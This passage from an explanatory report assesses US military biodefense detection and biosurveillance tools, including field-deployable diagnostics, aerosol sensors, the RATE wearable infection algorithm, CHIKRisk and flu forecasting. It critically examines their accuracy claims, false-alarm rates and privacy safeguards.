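The database also limits what the program can identify. SPADES can find a known germ that nobody thought to test for, but it cannot match a virus unlike anything in the database, and it could identify an engineered bacterium as its harmless parent. In *CB BAA HDTRA122S0002 CALL 7*, with proposals due on September 2, 2026, JSTO seeks AI that can detect traces of genetic engineering, such as leftover laboratory DNA, and give a probability that someone altered the organism. The call sets no numerical accuracy target. (The consultancy Everglade hosts a copy, which names JSTO but has no issue date.)

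### Shield and Spear

The office's diagnostics strategy, called "Shield and Spear", uses sequencing first and then PCR. The "shield" is a set of broad tools, mainly untargeted sequencing, that can identify an unfamiliar agent early. The "spear" is a targeted test made on the spot for that agent. Troops would run it on PCR devices they already have, so the military would not need to ship new ones. Using the two methods this way makes sense given how they compared in the Johns Hopkins experiment, because a unit might sequence a few samples but need to test hundreds of people.

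To make such a test, a team finds a stretch of the agent's genome that other organisms lack, designs primers for it and makes the primers on a portable DNA synthesizer. The team then checks that the test reacts to the agent but not to its relatives. Stephanie Calderwood, head of the office's diagnostics branch, told Bunja that the goal is to go from sample to deployable test in "a matter of hours, not weeks". Bunja writes that AI can speed up every stage from identification to manufacture, but does not say how much time it has saved.

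Designing the primers for a new test may be easier than checking the test properly, which requires samples from infected and uninfected people. These samples are scarce at the start of an outbreak. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to replace its first COVID-19 test kits because one component gave unreliable results in many laboratories.

Dragon Medic is the office's effort to make tests in the field, but the name first referred to a project at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) to lend commercial PCR and sequencing devices to field units and collect their feedback. One of the project's leaders told Lagasse (2024), in *Portable pathogen detector nabs acquisition innovation award for USAMRIID*, that the team was testing a way of using the devices, not developing new technology. The Defense Health Agency's *When in Doubt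 Call USAMRIID* (2025) gives the full name, Diagnostic Readiness Adaptive Global Operational Network and Mobile Embedded Diagnostic Capability, and describes a first version that used targeted sequencing to look for suspected pathogens. By April 2026 Bunja was describing Dragon Medic as an "expeditionary diagnostic manufacturing capability". Good results with the borrowed devices would be little evidence that tests designed and made on site also work.

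### The 2026 exercises

The office's largest public trial of the year was SCOUT 26, held at Camp Dawson, West Virginia, from March 20 to 26. *JSTO’s SCOUT 26 Forges Future of CBRN Defense* (Bunja, 2026) reports that more than 100 service members, scientists and industry experts took part, while *Bridging the gap between lab, field* (Seaton, 2026) reports more than 100 service members alone. They used 18 prototypes in three scenarios: a drone dropping an unknown chemical on a supply point, radiological hazards blocking troop movements, and an attack on a mock port. Participants also commented on 16 early concepts, including a chip that detects airborne chemicals roughly as a mammal's nose does.

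Alongside the scenarios, 15 specialists from the Naval Research Laboratory and other groups tried to make a PCR test for a new biological threat in less than ten hours. DTRA's *SCOUT26 executed a Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) micro-experiment* (2026) explains that they used DNA and RNA synthesizers brought to the site. Bunja's statement that the team "worked to create" a test in that time leaves it unclear whether they finished one. None of the three accounts gives a detection limit or error rate for the test.

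User trials are a good way to find practical problems. A Marine told Seaton that all the equipment seemed intuitive on the table but that some of it was hard to use in the field, where she had to press buttons in thick gloves and keep track of everything. Trials can also show how long a procedure takes and whether a commander gets the result in time to use it.

Field trials are a poor way to measure accuracy. Organizers cannot release sarin or anthrax on a training ground, so they use harmless substitutes, and a week of scenarios allows few tests of each device. A detector that succeeded in 30 out of 30 independent trials could still miss almost one release in ten, at the 95 percent confidence level. When USAMRIID tested a sequencing tool at a military hospital in Kuwait, the team showed that it could set up the tool and start testing within hours, but Lagasse (2025), in *USAMRIID is advancing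 the next generation of pathogen detection*, reports that a fuller evaluation had to wait until the device returned to the laboratory.

The office has a program for measuring accuracy. In *From Benchtop to Battlefield*, Torres, Calderwood and colleagues describe a network in which the Naval Research Laboratory and USAMRIID measure detection limits, sensitivity and specificity, with USAMRIID handling dangerous pathogens. A third laboratory evaluates tests for chemical exposure, and the Naval Health Research Center runs the clinical studies. Four diagnostics from the program moved to CPE CBRND in three years, but Torres and colleagues report none of the measurements.

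A smaller trial, Micro-SCOUT, took place on July 21–25 at the Army's Chemical Biological Center. Service members tried commercial air samplers and biological detectors while a truck spread dust. *Warfighters Assess Emerging Biodefense Tech at DEVCOM CBC* (Games, 2026) reports that one airman found the equipment quicker and lighter, but it gives no figures for missed agents or false alarms.

In the year's other well-publicized drill, the fast response came from human experts rather than AI. In February, alongside the Arctic Edge exercise in Alaska and Greenland, a DTRA field team asked USAMRIID how to handle a simulated exposure to saxitoxin, a paralyzing shellfish poison. A standing panel of USAMRIID scientists, funded by the office, advised on protective equipment, treatment and decontamination in less than 24 hours. Bunja (2026) writes in *Supporting the Front Lines* that such coordination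 typically takes months, but gives no measured baseline. Sequencing would have helped little because a purified toxin contains almost no DNA.

### Chemical and aerosol sensors

Chemical detectors have to rely on other properties, such as how a substance absorbs light. One of the office's aims for chemical detection is to identify drug-based agents without touching them (Schoske, 2024). Mathews, Lalko and colleagues (2026) demonstrate one way to do this in *Standoff chemical identification of harmful aerosols*, using an experimental university instrument that can recognize an airborne fentanyl substitute.

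The instrument shines two infrared lasers through the air to a reflector and measures the light that returns. Each laser emits thousands of evenly spaced wavelengths, and the spacing differs slightly between the two. When the beams combine, each pair of neighboring wavelengths produces its own radio-frequency signal, so a single light sensor can record the whole spectrum in fine detail. Water vapor, carbon dioxide and methane absorb far more light than the particles do, but they absorb it in narrow lines, which software can fit and remove because the spectrum is so detailed. This leaves the particles' broad, faint pattern, a change of less than 1 percent for the fentanyl substitute.

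A neural network then compares the pattern with about 100 chemicals. Mathews and colleagues trained it mostly on simulated spectra for particles of many sizes, because size distorts the pattern. The network uses the slope of the spectrum at each wavelength, which varies less with particle size. A separate filter rejects patterns unlike anything in the training set, so the network does not have to assign an unknown chemical to a known category. For mixtures, the software subtracts the first chemical it identifies and repeats the search on the remainder.

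The system took five minutes to identify the substitute at about 10 milligrams per cubic meter in a cloud one meter across. The test chamber also held oleic acid, which is common in cooking fumes. The researchers estimate that breathing fentanyl at 667 milligrams per cubic meter for one minute would be lethal, so the detector has a wide margin for that drug. The margin would be narrower for the most toxic warfare agents. Breathing 10 milligrams per cubic meter for five minutes is equivalent to breathing 50 for one minute, and the researchers' lethal range for such agents starts in the tens.

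A detector's sensitivity in a test chamber does not show how often it would give false alarms on an ordinary day. Every detector needs a cutoff for sounding the alarm. A lower cutoff catches weaker releases but also lets diesel smoke and pollen cause more false alarms. A better model can reduce both missed releases and false alarms by distinguishing agents from harmless particles more accurately, but it still needs a cutoff.

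In a call for proposals, JSTO requested a portable sensor that detects biological particles and triggers a sampler to collect them. Current triggers use lasers to make particles glow, but according to the call, exhaust, dust, pollen and smoke can all cause false readings. JSTO suggests several approaches, including machine learning.

| Requirement | Minimum | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting relevant agents | 90% | 99% |
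| False alarms | one per 24 hours | one per 72 hours |
| Response time | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Harmless substances rejected | three common ones | a mixture of five |

A sensor that met the minimum could miss one release in ten and give a false alarm every day. Since real attacks are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false. This may be tolerable for a trigger, because a false alarm only wastes sampling supplies, but it would be much harder to accept if troops had to put on masks at every alarm.

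False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of sensors grows. In 2019 the office asked whether chemical sensors could be small and cheap enough to leave behind, and the Army's Chemical Biological Center responded with card-sized devices that drones and robots can scatter ahead of troops. If each of 50 sensors gave one false alarm a day, troops would get 50 a day. Requiring two neighboring sensors to go off before raising an alarm would help, but a passing truck could set off both, and a small release might reach only one.

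The office's April 2024 exercise in the West Texas desert tested the devices' range, data flow and communications. The devices contained commercial sensing elements in place of the ones that will detect specific warfare agents. *Deployable Microsensors* (Feeney, 2025) lists measuring the system's "detection confidence" among the next steps.

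## Health data from people and populations

Biosurveillance means collecting and analyzing health and environmental data to detect disease or exposure early. The office has funded tools that warn when one person is falling ill and tools that warn when a population faces an outbreak. Both rely on indirect signs, such as a raised heart rate or an unusually hot, dry season, so they need no sample of the agent. But these signs have many harmless causes, and false alarms are as much of a problem as they are for sensors that sample the air.

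### The RATE algorithm

The office's best-known tool for individuals is the Rapid Analysis of Threat Exposure (RATE), an algorithm that uses readings from a smartwatch and a ring to estimate whether the wearer is developing an infection. Philips, the health technology company, developed it in 2018 and 2019 under a program sponsored by DTRA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use. Route Fifty's *Body as biosensor* (2020) reports that the agency wanted a "check engine light" for the body. An alert would prompt the wearer to get tested earlier but would not identify the disease.

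DTRA's *Be Prepared* (2021) said RATE could warn of an infection by any pathogen up to 48 hours before obvious symptoms. The office has also said that RATE is more than 85 percent accurate.

Both figures probably come from research on hospital patients. Feng, Noren and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning-based clinical decision support for infection risk prediction*, trained a model on the records of 293,109 patients, of whom 36,782 had caught an infection in the hospital. The model used 163 vital signs and laboratory measurements, along with basic facts such as age. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed above 0.85 for the 48 hours before doctors first suspected an infection. (The researchers dated suspicion from the first order for a microbiology test or, at some hospitals, the first dose of antibiotics.)

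This result differs from the office's claim because an AUROC of 0.85 does not mean that 85 percent of the model's answers are right, and because a doctor may not suspect an infection until well after the patient feels ill. A watch also cannot run blood tests. When Feng and colleagues removed the laboratory results, the AUROC one hour before doctors suspected an infection fell from 0.88 to 0.81. This reduced model caught 45 percent of infected patients at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of uninfected ones.

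### From a night's sleep to a risk score

The Pentagon tried RATE on working troops during the COVID-19 pandemic. Conroy, Silva and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Real-time infection prediction with wearable physiological monitoring and AI*. Garmin watches and Oura rings recorded heart rate, time between heartbeats, breathing rate, skin temperature, blood oxygen and movement. The software used only readings taken during sleep, because exercise and stress change the same measurements during the day.

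For each measurement, the software calculated three kinds of numbers. The first summarized the latest night, for example with an average and a maximum. The second was a trend over up to seven nights, from –1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. The third compared recent nights with the wearer's own baseline, a ten-day window that ended a week earlier, because a resting heart rate of 65 may be normal for one soldier and a warning sign for another.

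A model made up of many small decision rules then combined these numbers into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers built in some medical knowledge by designing the model so that a higher temperature, heart rate or breathing rate could only raise the score. The typical score was 2, and they set the alert threshold at 11.

The first version relied on Philips's hospital data, which did not transfer well. Hospitals measure core body temperature, while the ring measures skin temperature, and blood oxygen readings from a consumer device were much less useful. The team therefore trained later versions on the troops' own readings and test results.

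### What the military study found

Between June 2020 and April 2021, 9,381 people enrolled and 491 of them reported a COVID-19 diagnosis. The main test of the algorithm included only 128 infected and 1,415 uninfected people, because the researchers required at least ten nights of data and readings from both devices. The AUROC was 0.82. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of infections, RATE wrongly flagged 11 percent of uninfected people over a 14-day period. The score crossed the threshold in 29 (57 percent) of 51 further cases that came in after the researchers had assembled their data.

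RATE would probably produce more false alarms in real use than in the study. Conroy and colleagues excluded infected people without symptoms and uninfected people with symptoms, so the model had to separate people who were ill with COVID-19 from people who felt fine, but an ordinary unit also includes people with colds. The score also rose after a second vaccine dose. Some of these alerts would be useful in a tool meant to detect any infection, but RATE cannot distinguish a cold from early illness caused by a biological attack.

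The average warning came 2.3 days before the COVID-19 test, not before symptoms. Everyone in the infected group had reported symptoms in the two weeks before testing, so some may have felt ill before the alert. Data also sometimes took 24 to 48 hours to reach the system, which could take up most of the warning time. Philips, however, states on its website that the study predicted infections an average of 48 hours before symptoms emerged. According to *Military Expanding the Use of Fitness Trackers to Detect Disease Outbreaks*, a Military.com article reposted by the U.S. Army, the Pentagon claimed that the algorithm had also predicted infections in people without symptoms, whom the published test excluded.

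### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

When few people are infected, most of the alerts from a test that is right 85 percent of the time can be false. Suppose that 10 people in a force of 1,000 are infected, and that a test gives the right answer for 85 percent of the infected and 85 percent of the healthy. On average, it will flag 8.5 infected people and 148.5 healthy ones, so only about 5 percent of its alerts will be correct. A test that never gave an alert would be 99 percent accurate in the same force, but it would detect no infections.

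The table extends the example. The second row assumes that the test must flag a person twice and that its errors on the two occasions are unrelated. The third adds a follow-up test that catches 95 percent of infections and clears 99 percent of healthy people. The last row uses the error rates from the military study.

| Method (1,000 people, 10 infected) | Infected people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Alerts that are correct |
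|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 85% right for both groups | 8.5 | 148.5 | 5% |
| Two unrelated flags required | 7.2 | 22.3 | 24% |
| One flag, then a follow-up test | 8.1 | 1.5 | 84% |
| RATE's measured rates | 6 | 109 | 5% |

The assumed rate of 10 infections per 1,000 is close to the rate recorded in the study, about one case per 87 two-week monitoring periods.

Repeated readings help less than the second row suggests, because their errors are often related. A soldier who sleeps badly at high altitude will probably sleep badly the next night too. If any single night can set off an alert, more nights mean more false alarms. RATE's false-alarm rate was under 1 percent a day, but that could still mean several people falsely flagged each day in a unit of 1,000.

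A follow-up test makes a much bigger difference. In the illustration, medics would test 157 people instead of 1,000 and find most of the infections. So RATE could be useful where tests are scarce and a false alarm means only an extra swab, but it would be a poor basis for quarantining people without a test.

It is unclear whether any military unit still uses RATE. On an undated page, Philips writes that the system now has more advanced algorithms and newer wearables, and suggests uses for nurses, cruise lines and older people at home. Philips names no current military program there. In the Military.com article, a Philips manager offers to license the score to anyone who wants it. The Pentagon is still interested in wearables, but much of that interest concerns sleep, diet and fitness.

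### Consent and privacy

Ethics boards approved the RATE study in advance, and every participant gave informed consent. DTRA stressed that the demonstration would keep identity and location confidential. Participants received randomly generated logins, and the study platform collected their age, height, weight and existing medical conditions, but not their names or locations.

These safeguards had limits. The readings passed through the device makers' cloud services before reaching the study. At each site, coordinators and lead researchers could see every participant's risk score and survey answers. Staff also checked positive results with the participants concerned, so someone at the site could link a record to a person.

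A research volunteer can refuse or drop out, but a soldier may find that harder if a commander favors the program. Routine use would also require deciding who gets the alert, since a medic might use it to arrange a test, while a commander might use it to take someone off a mission. *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness*, a 2025 paper on military wearables, suggests giving commanders unit-level data. That would protect individuals better, though less so in a unit of eight people. The devices can also endanger a whole unit. In 2018 a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases, and the Pentagon then barred deployed personnel from using location features.

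### CHIKRisk

The office's most fully documented tool for populations is CHIKRisk, which maps the risk of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. DTRA's *CHIKRisk* (2020) reports that the agency developed the tool over three years with the Universities Space Research Association. The military's Global Emerging Infections Surveillance program (GEIS) used the maps to tell troops when and where to take precautions such as insect repellent and bed nets. Chikungunya had no vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration approved one in 2023.

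Researchers match the place and date of each past outbreak with the local rainfall, temperature, humidity and soil moisture, then add population and the known range of the two mosquito species that carry the virus. A model learns which conditions accompany outbreaks and scores the rest of the world each month. To project up to six months ahead, the team replaces the observed weather with a climate forecast.

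*Mapping, Monitoring and Forecasting Climate-sensitive Diseases* (Anyamba, 2020) compared four kinds of model on data held back from training. The best, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was right 89 percent of the time with observed weather and 86 percent with forecast weather. In a separate check, the current maps had marked about 80 percent of the locations with reported chikungunya activity as at risk, and the forecast maps about 70 percent.

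These results are useful, but Anyamba does not report how much of the map was marked as at risk but had no outbreak afterward. A map that marked the whole tropics as at risk would include nearly every outbreak but be almost useless to a commander. The list of outbreaks also overrepresents countries that look for the disease and report it, so the model may underestimate the risk where surveillance is poor.

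The office seems to have been involved early in the project. Anyamba (2021) credits JSTO with the app's design, testing and deployment, and GEIS with field testing and integration. The work continued in a NASA-backed project to build a successor, MEDINA, that would add dengue, Zika, Rift Valley fever and hantavirus. *Machine Learning, Climate Variability and Disease Dynamics (MEDINA)* (Anyamba, April 2024) rated the chikungunya model at level 8 on NASA's nine-level scale of readiness for practical use, but the new app only at 2 to 3. It still listed GEIS as a partner, but not DTRA. The ProMED alert service, one of CHIKRisk's main sources of outbreak reports, was no longer available to the project. It is uncertain whether CHIKRisk is still running in 2026.

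### Social media and flu forecasts

The Biosurveillance Ecosystem (BSVE) had a much broader purpose. DTRA's *Predicting The Next Epidemic* (2016) describes it as cloud-based software, then in development, that would search public information such as social media and news for early signs of an epidemic and help military decision-makers respond. Its open design let developers add their own applications. A fair test would compare the date of the system's first alert for each outbreak with the date of the first official report, and count false alarms. There is little public evidence that anyone has run such a test or uses the system today.

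Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2017) reported that DTRA had funded a study of tweets and illness in military communities. Tweets expressing sadness and neutral opinions were most common when flu-like illness was high. The laboratory said the next step was to predict illness, and in December 2017 its researchers published a forecasting study, probably part of the same work.

Volkova, Ayton and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting influenza-like illness dynamics for military populations using neural networks*, combined clinic records from 31 military locations with 171 million tweets posted within 25 miles of them. They used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier weeks, to predict the share of clinic visits that would be for flu-like illness. At six of the locations they compared it with two older methods, AdaBoost and a support vector machine (SVM). The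 figures are average percentage errors for forecasts one week ahead:

| Data used | LSTM | AdaBoost | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past clinic visits only | 15.5% | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| Tweets only (single words) | 20.4% | 29.9% | 70.3% |

The neural network, an LSTM, was clearly better at using tweets, but the best forecast came from an older method using clinic records. Across all 31 locations, adding tweets to the clinic data raised the correlation between the LSTM's forecasts and actual illness from 0.71 to 0.82, but reduced its average error only from about 22 to 21 percent. These figures assume that the labels on the study's two error tables are swapped, as they appear to be. Tweets could be more useful where clinic data are missing, though forecasts were often worst at overseas locations with few tweets.

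Volkova and colleagues encrypted usernames and published only combined results. An ethics board approved the work. They do not report asking the users for consent. For one part of the study, they selected 2,169 people whose profiles mentioned a military connection.

The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division produces the military's routine flu forecasts and has run a yearly forecasting challenge since 2019. In *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, Cherukuri, Bova and colleagues (2025) compared an LSTM with the division's other models on the 2023–2024 season. The LSTM ranked first on a score that rewards both accuracy and appropriate confidence, but a simpler statistical model had the lowest percentage error, with a median of 37.5 percent. In the last two weeks of December, flu rose to 0.5 and then 0.8 percent of outpatient visits, while the LSTM and the average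 of the older models both predicted about 0.2 percent and missed the peak. The LSTM may have missed it because it was trained on only one earlier season. Their report mentions no role for DTRA.

### What the Army wants

Under its 2026 biodefense strategy, the Army aims to be able to fight and win in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it*). Officials want warning early enough to act on, and they expect AI to help provide it by combining environmental, medical, logistics and intelligence data. The strategy's lead author, Lt. Col. David Kingery, said the system would speed up early analysis and always keep a human in the loop (Vincent, 2026, *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*).

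Combining sources could reduce false alarms. A cluster of wearable alerts is more likely to be real if clinic visits are rising and a nearby air sensor has also gone off. But the combination needs testing on data from past outbreaks and from ordinary weeks. Vincent reports no such test and names no supplier. The article does not mention JSTO, although JSTO would normally be responsible for early research on such a system. The officials said that the Army's data systems would have to work with those of the other services, and that a Pentagon-wide biodefense policy was coming.
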